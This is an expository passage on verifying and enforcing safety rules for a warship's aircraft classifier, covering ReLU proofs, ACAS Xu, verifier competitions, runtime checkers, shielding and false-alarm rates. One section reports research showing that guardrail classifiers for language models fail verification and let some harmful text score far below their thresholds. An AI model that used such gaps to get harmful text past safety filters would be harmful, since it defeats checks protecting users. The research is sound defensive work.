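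A very small network shows how a proof works. It has two inputs, the lock and the aircraft's speed s. The speed is 0 for a typical airliner, −1 for the slowest aircraft the ship can meet and 1 for the fastest. Two ReLUs, a and b, feed a score for "hostile", and the score for "neutral" is fixed:

- a = max(0, lock + 2s)
- b = max(0, lock − 2s)
- hostile = a + b
- neutral = 1

Without a lock, the score for "hostile" is twice the absolute difference between the aircraft's speed and an airliner's, so the network labels an aircraft hostile if its speed differs from an airliner's by more than 0.5. The lock rule requires the network to label the aircraft hostile at every speed when the lock is 1.

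The quickest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit can take. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, the engineer sets each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller. With the lock at 1, the total inside a lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 2 = 3, so a lies between 0 and 3, and so does b. The score for "hostile" therefore lies between 0 and 6, and since 0 is less than 1, the method cannot prove the rule.

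The interval check has not found a counterexample either. Interval bounds allow a and b to both be 0, which cannot happen because both depend on the same speed. Case splitting removes this error. Each ReLU is either on, when its total is positive, or off, when it outputs zero. Once the engineer fixes which units are on, only linear arithmetic remains.

| a | b | Speeds in this case | Score for "hostile" |
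|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | −0.5 to 0.5 | (1 + 2s) + (1 − 2s) = 2 |
| On | Off | 0.5 to 1 | 1 + 2s, at least 2 |
| Off | On | −1 to −0.5 | 1 − 2s, at least 2 |
| Off | Off | None | Impossible |

"Hostile" scores at least 2 in every possible case and "neutral" always scores 1, so the network obeys the lock rule at every speed.

Suppose training had given the lock a weight of 0.4 in both units instead of 1. With both units on, the score for "hostile" would be 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and "neutral" would score higher. An attacker that locked on while flying at an airliner's speed would be a counterexample.

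Instead of splitting the units, the engineer could split the range of speeds, from −1 to 1, into eight equal pieces. Interval bounds on each piece then show that the original network's score for "hostile" is at least 1.5. This works well with few inputs, but the number of pieces grows quickly as inputs are added. Splitting the units has a similar problem, because each ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

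### The ACAS Xu networks

Networks of that size became the standard test after *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been using a table of advisories that took up more than 2 gigabytes, and 45 small networks could replace it in under 3 megabytes. The table gave the developers reference answers for many inputs, which the ship's engineer lacks. But it covered only separate points, and a network could still give a dangerous advisory between them.

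Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction in which it lies, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses among the 45 networks according to its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

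Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, most of them similar to the ship's rules. One forbids a label, as the weak lock rule does. If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching fast, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict". Another requires a label, as the original lock rule does. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory must be "strong right". The table gives the results for seven of the ten properties. The tool proved the other three, each on a single network.

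| Situation | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| Intruder ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
| Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone flies | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 proofs |
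| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proof |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |

The 35 counterexamples did not lead to a repair. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks. The counterexample in the last row revealed a real fault, a discrepancy between a network and the table that simulations had also shown. The developers planned to retrain that network.

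Even a successful proof may cover very little. The property about an approaching intruder applies only when the drone is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart would meet in less than a second, leaving too little time for a turn to help much. An engineer using the property in a real system would want to extend it to greater distances.

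Reluplex, the tool that Katz and colleagues built, avoided checking most of the possible cases. It looks for a counterexample with the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities, and at first lets some ReLUs have the wrong output. It then corrects them one at a time and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after correcting it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest. The 42 proofs about the approaching intruder took nearly eight hours in total. General-purpose solvers did much worse. Z3, which suits rule bases well, solved none of eight simple queries about these networks within four hours each.

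### What verifiers can handle now

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of a contest held in July 2026. The contest included 186 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Three tools settled all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per query.

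The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the contest. It replaces each ReLU with straight-line bounds that preserve how the units depend on the inputs, and splits the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. For the two-unit network, the bounds prove the rule without any splitting. A ReLU's output is never less than its total, so the score for "hostile" is at least (1 + 2s) + (1 − 2s), which equals 2 because the speed terms cancel.

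Verifiers can sometimes handle large networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some of the properties let only one pixel change. Some much smaller networks remain difficult. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 deliberately hard queries on a set of image classifiers that their designer had trained to be easier to verify, and 123 of 200 queries on two small vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models. A ship's classifier with a few dozen named inputs and several hundred ReLUs would probably be manageable. The contest's new file format can also express rules that compare two runs of the same network, such as requiring a label to stay the same when a transponder fails.

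The tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had an AI model, Claude, write its code over two months. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries. Those proofs may be correct, but the designers of the queries had filtered out nearly all the cases with counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reported proofs would probably have gone unnoticed.

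The contest does not yet require tools to produce proofs that another program can check. Without such a proof, the engineer can run two unrelated verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

Many verifiers model arithmetic as exact, but the ship's computer rounds at every step, so rounding could reverse the order of two nearly equal scores in operation. The engineer can guard against this by requiring the score for "hostile" to be the highest by a small margin that exceeds any likely rounding error.

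### When the input is a raw signal or text

All these proofs require the rule's condition to be described in terms of the inputs. Suppose the designers remove the named lock input and feed the network thousands of raw samples from the ship's antenna. "The aircraft has a radar lock" then has no definition in terms of the samples, just as Salay and Czarnecki could not define a pedestrian in pixels. A text filter that must block threats has the same problem. The engineer can still run a verifier, but must first find a region of the input space that stands in for the condition.

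The simplest substitute is a small neighbourhood around a known example. The engineer takes a recording of a real lock and uses the verifier to check that the label stays "hostile" if every sample changes by at most some amount δ. Katz and colleagues ran this kind of check around five points in one ACAS Xu network. At the first point, the tool found that the advisory could change within a δ of 0.05 and proved that it could not within 0.025. At three other points, the advisory could not change for δ up to at least 0.1. Such a proof covers slightly noisy copies of the recording, but not a lock from another radar or at another range.

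Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The contest's text queries therefore use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent sentences. Their designers rewrote each sentence in several ways that kept its meaning, then found the smallest box containing the embeddings of all the versions. The classifiers had only 128 hidden units and were trained specifically to resist errors inside such boxes. Even so, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of 1,080 boxes and proved that the other 418 contained none. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, since a box also contains points that no sentence produces.

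Learned activation patterns can cover more inputs than neighbourhoods. A pattern records, for each hidden unit, whether it must be on, must be off or may be either. The verifier tries to prove that every input with that pattern gets the intended label. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the part of an ACAS Xu head-on encounter where the advisory should be "weak left". Neighbourhoods around three reference points covered 4.23% of it. A pattern shared by the three points covered 10.61%, and one learned from the whole area covered 26.36%.

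They then loosened the last pattern. Their basic procedure frees one unit at a time and keeps the change if the verifier can still prove the label. Coverage rose to 32.43%. In the two-unit network with a lock, for example, the pattern "both on" covers speeds between −0.5 and 0.5. The network also outputs "hostile" when either unit is off, so the engineer can free both and cover every speed.

About two-thirds of the "weak left" area still lay outside the best pattern. A more basic objection to using patterns for a safety rule is that they describe inputs the network processes alike, and these may not be the inputs that are alike in the world. If the network fails to recognise a new kind of lock, that signal may well produce a different pattern, and the proof would then be valid but would not cover it.

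### Regions fitted to guardrail classifiers

A third kind of region surrounds examples inside the network, after most of the processing is done. In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues used such regions to check guardrail classifiers, which screen text going into or out of a language model and block harmful material. They trained three, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked how each handled toxic text.

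Each classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its last step, the classification head, computes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant, and uses an increasing function to convert the total into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues collected the lists for 10,000 harmful texts, treated each list as a point, and drew a box around the points, rotating the axes so that the box fit closely. They then checked whether every point in the box scored above the threshold.

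This check needs no search. As with interval bounds, the lowest total comes from setting each number to the worse end of its range:

lowest total = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is the weight of the i-th number, lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of its range, and b is the constant. If that total gives a score above the threshold, every other point in the box does too.

An invented example with two numbers shows how the check works and how it can mislead. The first number has a weight of 2 and runs from 1 to 3, the second has a weight of −1 and runs from 0 to 2, and the constant is 0.5. The lowest total in the box is 2 − 2 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the box passes if the threshold corresponds to a total of 0. Adding a harmful text whose numbers are 0.5 and 0 changes the result. The classifier blocks this text, because its total is 1.5, but including it extends the box down to 0.5 in the first direction. The lowest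 total is now 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the box fails, even though no text lies at the corner with that total.

All three classifiers failed verification with every box configuration, including configurations with several smaller boxes around clusters of examples. Kezins and colleagues could not turn the failing points back into text. To show that the failures were not limited to parts of the boxes without examples, they ran the classifiers on the examples used to build the boxes and found harmful texts with scores as low as 0.002, far below every threshold. These are real errors, but they also make the proof less impressive, because a single box around all the examples must fail if any example fails, and running the classifier on the examples would have revealed that.

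Kezins and colleagues also tested how well a box represents harmful text. They drew boxes around 9,900 harmful texts and tried them on 100 new harmful texts and 100 benign ones. Recall is the share of the new harmful texts that fall inside. Their precision is the share of benign texts that fall outside, although the word usually means the share of texts inside that are harmful. Llama's single box had a recall of only 23% and a precision of 89%. Using several smaller boxes raised recall to at most 28% and cut precision to about 64%. GPT-2's single box had a recall of 83% and a precision of 56%.

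Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's low recall to the way larger models spread out their representations of harm, but the number of dimensions may explain much of it. In any one direction, a new text from the same source as the 9,900 earlier ones has about a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside their range. Llama's lists contain 4,096 numbers, so if the directions were independent, only about 44% of such texts would fall inside the box. The same calculation for lists of 768 numbers, the length in the smallest version of GPT-2, gives 86%, close to the recall Kezins and colleagues found for GPT-2.

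If Llama's classifier had passed the check on a box with 23% recall, the proof would cover roughly 23 of every 100 harmful texts. The rest would probably include the most unusual texts, which are the most likely to get past a filter. The proof would also cover only the classification head, so unusual wording could still lead the earlier layers to produce a list of numbers typical of harmless text.

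Kezins and colleagues also defined a region statistically, by fitting bell-shaped distributions to the harmful examples. They then calculated how much of each distribution lay above the classifier's threshold. At the threshold that best balanced false positives and false negatives, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures depend on how well the distributions fit the examples. Llama's classifier caught all 100 harmful texts in a separate test, so its 80% may partly reflect a poor fit.

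Lowering the threshold raised BERT's figure to 100% and GPT-2's to 98%. But BERT's classifier then also blocked 59 of 100 benign texts, and GPT-2's blocked 83. A filter that blocks everything would score 100%, so these results are close to trivial compliance.

### Testing on locked aircraft

If the verifier runs out of time, or nobody can find a region that represents the rule's condition, the engineer can still test the classifier. Testing it against a partial safety rule is much easier than testing it as a whole, because the rule supplies the expected answer. Under the lock rule, that answer is "hostile" for every aircraft with a lock.

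The engineer only needs to know from some other source that a lock was in progress, not how to define a lock in terms of raw samples. On a test range, for example, a friendly aircraft can lock onto the ship and record when the lock begins and ends. The engineer then runs the ship's recordings from those periods through the classifier and counts every label other than "hostile" as a violation.

The test cases must all meet the rule's condition. If only one track in 10,000 included a lock, a random sample of 3,000 tracks would contain no locks about three-quarters of the time. The classifier would then pass even though the rule never applied.

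Suppose the engineer tests 3,000 independent locked cases and finds no violation. This does not prove that violations never happen, but it does limit how common they can be. If the true violation rate is p, each case passes with probability 1 − p, and all n cases pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

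p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 cases it gives 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%.

That may not be low enough. Showing that the rate is below one violation in a million locks would take about three million cases without a violation. Katz and colleagues mention that earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those were independent and none failed, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about two in a million. Katz and colleagues point out that this still would not prove that the networks had no faults.

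The cases must also be independent. If the engineer cuts 30 recordings into 100 slices each, the slices from one recording share the same radar, weather and pilot, and may all pass or fail together. In the worst case the 3,000 slices count as only 30 cases, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

The limit applies only to the mix of situations the test cases came from. If 30 of the 3,000 cases involve a new type of radar, the limit for that radar alone is again about 10%. An enemy who knows this can choose the new radar every time. The engineer should therefore set a limit for each important type of radar, range and weather, and test enough cases of each.

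Testing can also cover the cases that a partial proof leaves out. Suppose a fitted region contains 23% of locks, and a verifier has proved that the whole classifier labels everything in it "hostile". If 3,000 independent locks from outside the region pass testing, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 77% of 0.1%, or about 0.08%. The same number of tests without any proof would give a limit of 0.1%, so a proof with such low recall adds little.

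Random tests are poor at finding rare failures, so the engineer should also search for them deliberately. A common method starts from a locked case and repeatedly makes small changes that lower the score for "hostile". This can expose a violation quickly, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. The 2026 competition included queries with planted counterexamples meant to be hard for this kind of search to find. One simple tool that relied on such a search found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

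If one violation turns up among the 3,000 random cases, the limit rises to about 0.16%. The engineer may retrain the network and run the same cases again, but finding no violations would not justify the 0.1% limit, because the repair was designed with those cases in mind. To justify that limit, the engineer needs to test the retrained network on 3,000 new random cases.

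## Enforcing the rule while the system runs

An engineer can keep forbidden labels from reaching the crew even without proving that the network obeys the lock rule or collecting three million clean tests. An output checker, a small separate program between the classifier and the screen, compares each label with the safety rules and blocks or replaces any label that breaks one. Rushby proposed much the same check for finished loading plans, but the ship's checker has to work while an aircraft may be approaching.

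### Checking each label

The checker runs whenever the classifier produces a label or a sensor reports something new. For each track it takes these steps:

1. Read the proposed label, the classifier's scores, and the sensor reports that the rules mention.
2. Find every safety rule whose condition holds.
3. Keep only the labels that all of those rules allow.
4. If the proposed label is among them, pass it on unchanged.
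5. If it isn't, output the remaining label with the highest score.
6. If no label remains, output none and report a fault.

Suppose the network scores an aircraft in a corridor 6.1 for "neutral", 4.0 for "hostile", 2.5 for "unknown" and 0.7 for "friend", and the warning receiver reports a lock. Under the original lock rule, only "hostile" remains, so the checker outputs it. Under the weak lock rule, "unknown" also remains, but the checker still outputs "hostile" because it has the higher score. If the engineer has left the conflict between the original lock rule and the IFF rule unresolved, the checker will report a fault for an aircraft with both a lock and a reply, when a classification is urgently needed.

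The checker doesn't use the classifier's internals, so it works with a network of any size. It can also enforce the lock rule on a network that receives only raw antenna samples, because it can take the lock from the warning receiver. It is also simple enough to verify. If it picks replacements from a fixed list instead of by score, its output for the lock and IFF rules depends only on the lock, the reply and the proposed label, so an engineer can test all 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations.

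In *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) built a checker of this kind into a network as an extra last layer. The layer reorders the scores instead of only replacing the label, because some systems use the whole ranking. In the example, it would give "hostile" the score of 6.1 and "neutral" the score of 4.0. It keeps the network's first choice whenever the rules allow it. They tested the layer on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, 36 of which violated at least one of the properties they used. With the extra layer, all 45 satisfied the properties, and processing each input took an average of 0.26 milliseconds longer.

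Leino and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy, but their test could hardly have revealed one. The networks' training data is not public, so the researchers used the original networks' outputs as the labels for the test points. Correcting a violation would not have changed the advisory at any of these points. On the ship, enforcing the lock rule always changes the label, and whether the new label is better depends on whether the lock is real.

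### Four responses to a forbidden label

The checker can respond in ways other than replacing the label. The table compares four responses to an aircraft that the classifier labels neutral while the receiver reports a lock.

| Response | What the crew see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override | "Hostile" | A false lock report makes a harmless aircraft hostile |
| Withhold | No label | The crew may fall back on what they already believed |
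| Refer | "Neutral", a lock warning and a request to decide | Somebody has to have the time and attention |
| Log | "Neutral" | No protection at the time |

Withholding the label satisfies the weak lock rule but breaks the original one. It is also a mild signal, and probably would not have alarmed the officer in charge on the Stark any more than the "unknown" symbol did.

Referring the conflict to an operator preserves information that an override discards. The operator learns that the classifier had evidence for "neutral", and may know that a friendly missile battery is operating nearby. But people cannot always respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less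 than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit warned him, and his instructor called three times over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved him by rolling the wings level and pulling the aircraft up without waiting for a response.

Logging alone suits a trial period, before anybody relies on the checker. The engineer should also keep a log alongside any other response the ship uses. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) measures the intervention rate, the share of situations in which a controller proposes something outside the permitted set. A high rate indicates that the controller and its safety component are poorly matched. On the ship, a sudden rise could come from a kind of aircraft the classifier handles badly, a fault in the receiver, or the arrival of attackers. Somebody has to investigate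 the logged cases to find the cause.

### Runtime assurance and shielding

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism filters the commands of a pilot or program that nobody has fully verified. The usual arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, has a complex high-performance controller, a simple safe one, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical equipment. The safe controller can be simple enough to verify because it only has to maintain or restore safety. It doesn't have to do the complex controller's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

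The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the system's maker, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may come from different years. These counts leave out needless pull-ups, which also matter to pilots. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command states that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

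Shielding applies the same idea to programs that learn by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places for the shield. It can come before the learner and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the learner and replace only the unsafe actions it chooses. On the ship, a shield could likewise remove the forbidden labels before the classifier picks one, or correct a forbidden label afterwards.

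A shield often has to act well before anything goes wrong. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. To brake in time, the shield needs a model of how the car moves, and its guarantee fails if the model is wrong. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing shielding methods for assuming that such a model is fixed and correct. Enforcing the lock rule requires less prediction, because a checker can change a label at any moment.

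A recent application shows how well such a mechanism can work, and how it depends on its model. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a safety filter called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The filter repeatedly simulates an escape manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the escape command:

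command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × escape, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))

The constant β sets how early the filter intervenes. If β is 1, a margin of 3 leaves the pilot with 95% of the control, and a margin of 0.1 leaves about 10%.

In September 2024 a human pilot flew 14 tests in a jet and deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-load. Few safety filters have been tested this way. The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet in the altitude test and out of the forbidden airspace in the others. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, although the g-load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter enforced that limit only by capping the pilot's command, and the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Singletary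 runs a company that develops this kind of technology. Even if the tests were independent, 14 successes would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 19%.

All these systems can fall back on an action that is nearly always safe, such as pulling up, turning away or braking, so the mechanism can take over without knowing much about the situation. Aircraft identification has no equally safe label. A wrong "hostile" label endangers an airliner, a wrong "neutral" label endangers the ship, and "unknown" is safe only if the crew respond to it properly. An override on the ship is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for it.

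### What the receiver reports

The lock rule applies to aircraft that have locked on to the ship, but the checker cannot observe whether an aircraft has done so. Instead, it enforces a rule that requires the label "hostile" for any track to which the system has attached a lock report. The two rules differ whenever the receiver misses a lock, reports one that isn't there, or links a real one to the wrong aircraft.

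*The Use of Knowledge Based Systems Techniques in ESM Processing* (Palfreyman, 1986) explains how such a receiver works. The receiver measures each radar pulse's bearing, frequency, width, strength and time of arrival. Pulses from many radars arrive mixed together, so a processor sorts them into chains, ideally one for each radar, though Palfreyman says this is seldom possible. Changes in strength along a chain reveal how the radar's antenna is scanning. The system then compares the chain with a library of known radars and lists possible matches, each with a measure of confidence.

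An error in the sorting affects every later step. Palfreyman writes that the automatic systems of his day often gave several possible answers or a wrong one in combat conditions, because of jamming, dense signals, complex radars and powerful friendly transmitters nearby. He worked for a company developing a replacement, so he had a reason to stress these faults. Receivers have had forty years to improve since then, but so have the radars they detect.

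After identifying the radar, the system must decide which aircraft carries it. Suppose the receiver's bearing can be wrong by two degrees either way, and an airliner 40 miles away and an attacker 25 miles away are one degree apart in bearing. If the attacker locks on and the system attaches the report to the airliner, the checker changes the airliner's label to "hostile" and leaves the attacker as "neutral". The airliner rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to aircraft without a reported lock. Every label obeys the rules as the software applies them, but the crew now have a reason to fire on the airliner and no warning about the attacker.

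If the receiver detects 99% of real locks and the system attaches 95% of those to the right track, the attacker gets the label "hostile" in about 94% of cases (0.99 × 0.95). Even a perfect checker would miss the other 6%. A proof about the classifier doesn't cover those cases either, because it assumes that the lock input is correct.

When the bearing fits several aircraft, the checker could forbid the labels "friend" and "neutral" for all of them and tell the crew that one has locked on. This avoids a confident mistake, but in a busy air corridor it may put half a dozen airliners under suspicion.

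The engineer also has to test the whole chain, from the antenna to the screen. Harrison and Harrison (1994) argued in *Validating an embedded intelligent sensor control system* that a knowledge-based component in a control system may be impossible to test fully, and that engineers should compare how the surrounding system behaves with and without it. The engineer could repeat the test-range trials with other aircraft flying nearby on similar bearings, and record how often the system marked the right track as hostile with the checker on and with it off.

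### How many overrides are wrong

Even a good receiver can produce mostly false alarms when real locks are rare. In an invented example, the ship follows 100,000 tracks, of which 5 involve a real hostile lock. The receiver detects 99% of these locks and reports a false lock on 1 in 1,000 of the other tracks. Assume for now that every report leads to an override.

- Correct overrides: 5 × 0.99 = 4.95
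- Wrong overrides: 99,995 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Share that are wrong: 100 / (100 + 4.95) ≈ 95%

The receiver is wrong about only 1 in 1,000 harmless tracks, but harmless tracks outnumber attackers 20,000 to 1. The false report rate would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000 for even half of the overrides to be right.

The assumption overstates the checker's benefit. If the classifier already labels four of the five attackers hostile, the checker corrects at most one real error and still makes about 100 wrong corrections, so about 99% of its overrides are wrong. In a war, with 500 real locks among the 100,000 tracks, only about 17% of the same equipment's lock reports would be false.

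Suppose the ship has a second source with the same error rates, and the checker acts only if both report a lock. If their errors are independent, the expected number of correct overrides is 5 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 4.9, and the expected number of wrong ones is 99,995 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.1. Only about 2% of overrides are then wrong. However, the checker misses about 2% of real locks instead of 1%.

Most of that improvement disappears if the sources fail together. Two receivers may use the same library of radars, share an antenna, or pick up the same powerful transmitter on a friendly ship. Suppose some fraction of the first source's false reports have a cause that also produces a false report from the second, and the remaining errors are independent.

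| False reports with a shared cause | Wrong overrides | Share of overrides that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 18% |
| 10% | 10.1 | 67% |
| All | 100 | 95% |

The table assumes that the two sources still miss real locks independently. A new enemy radar that neither source recognises would make them miss together as well.

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated components remain vulnerable to correlated faults and design faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the faults they share. A second warning receiver of the same model is therefore a poor choice. A camera that identifies the aircraft as a fighter would be more independent, but it confirms only the type of aircraft, not the lock, and it may detect nothing at night or through cloud.

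### Seconds and attention

Waiting for a second source also takes time. One account of the Stark puts the lock a minute before the first hit, so the 45 seconds needed to arm the chaff would have left about 15 seconds for everything else. The checker needs only a tiny fraction of a second, but the receiver has to watch a signal long enough to distinguish a lock from a slow sweep, the system has to find the right track, and somebody has to notice the label. A second confirmation that took ten seconds would use most of those 15 seconds.

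The checker must also run as soon as a lock report arrives. If it ran only when the classifier updated its label, say every two seconds, it could respond up to two seconds late and might miss a very short lock. The checker also needs memory. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which hand back control as soon as conditions are safe, from latched ones, which wait for a stated release condition. If a "hostile" label has to outlast the lock, the checker must be latched.

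The crew's response depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the 100,000 tracks represent a year at sea, the single receiver produces about two lock reports a week, and only five of the year's reports are real. An officer who dismissed every report would be right about 95% of the time, and would learn from experience that dismissing them was sensible. Because of this effect, often called alarm fatigue, the crew could stop looking at the checker even though it complies perfectly with the rule.

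Making alerts more reliable creates the opposite danger, that the crew will trust them too much. With two independent sources, a false override would occur about once in ten years, so most of the crew would never see one. They might then stop looking for other evidence before acting on a "hostile" label, and they might take the lack of an alert as proof that an aircraft is harmless.

A reasonable compromise is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single lock report could trigger minor precautions, such as arming the chaff and calling the pilot, while the ship reserved its loudest alarm for confirmed locks. The screen should show the classifier's original label and the reason for the override, so that an officer can question the override, but this would give a crew under attack more to read.

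### Where a proof is stronger

Enforcement has advantages over proof. It works on networks that no verifier can handle, it acts on the running program instead of a mathematical description of it, and the engineer doesn't have to repeat the verification when the classifier changes. But a checker works only while it is running and the labels pass through it. A crew may switch it off, its computer may fail, or a new display may take labels directly from the classifier. A proof covers the classifier wherever the ship uses it, as long as nobody alters the classifier.

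Some rules are also better suited to proof than to a runtime check. The lock rule concerns one aircraft at one moment, so a checker has all the information required to test it. A rule that the label must stay the same when a transponder fails compares two inputs, only one of which has occurred. The checker would have to run the classifier again on a hypothetical input, and if the labels differed, it would still have no basis for choosing which one to show.

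*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares shielding with a method that repairs a controller once for each new obstacle and certifies the result. In 200 runs per method on each set of obstacles, the repaired controllers always succeeded, while the shielded ones succeeded in 97% of runs on one set and 99% on another. On the first of these sets, shielding took 573 seconds in total and repair took 96, because the shield had to intervene again each time the controller met the same obstacle. The repair method's developers ran the comparison. By the rule of three, 200 runs without a failure would alone only put the failure rate below about 1.5%, so the certificate is the main evidence for repair.

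A checker can also hide a fault that a proof would have exposed. With the ship's original five rules, it would correct the label of a slow attacker in a corridor once the receiver reported a lock, and the crew might never learn about the corridor condition that caused the error. But that condition also affects what the crew see in the minutes before the lock, when the checker has no rule to apply. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. An engineer who uses a checker should still search the classifier for counterexamples and correct the causes of any they find.

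## Measuring performance where the rules are silent

A classifier can obey every safety rule on the ship and still be bad at identifying aircraft. In the small example, the restricted lock, IFF and airliner rules permit more than one label for 12 of the 16 inputs, so the classifier can choose a poor label without breaking a rule. Good performance on those inputs falls under what Rushby called the desired competency requirement, and the engineer has to measure it by comparing the labels with somebody's judgement.

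### Choosing the standard before building

The comparison needs a "gold standard", the answer that counts as right, which can be either the truth or the judgement of experts. *The Problem of Evaluation*, an account of how the developers of MYCIN tested their program, explains why they chose expert judgement. Suppose MYCIN recommends drugs against the four most likely bacteria, and the laboratory later finds a fifth that no specialist had expected. The developers counted such advice as correct if the experts agreed with it, even if both turned out to be wrong.

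The real outcome can also mislead, because the decision may have helped cause it. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Performing and Managing Expert System Validation*, give the example of a bank that withdraws support from a company because an expert predicts trouble. When the company is in trouble a year later, the prediction looks better than it was. Similarly, an aircraft that turns away after a radio warning may have been an attacker or a lost airliner.

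A panel of officers therefore seems the more practical standard for the ship, but officers can be wrong. The watch on the Stark thought the Mirage was harmless, and a classifier that agreed with them would have scored well. When the engineer knows what an aircraft was, it makes sense to report a second score against the facts.

Rushby insists that everyone agree on the standard before construction begins and keep to it afterwards. Otherwise a team whose classifier does badly with one panel can look for a more lenient one. O'Keefe and O'Leary also reject letting the expert who supplied the knowledge approve the program, and suggest using experts from outside the project.

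### MYCIN's blind test

MYCIN's approval rate was about 75% in each of its first two evaluations. This disappointed its developers, who had wanted a majority of experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases. But they didn't know what a human specialist would have scored. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and one complained that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

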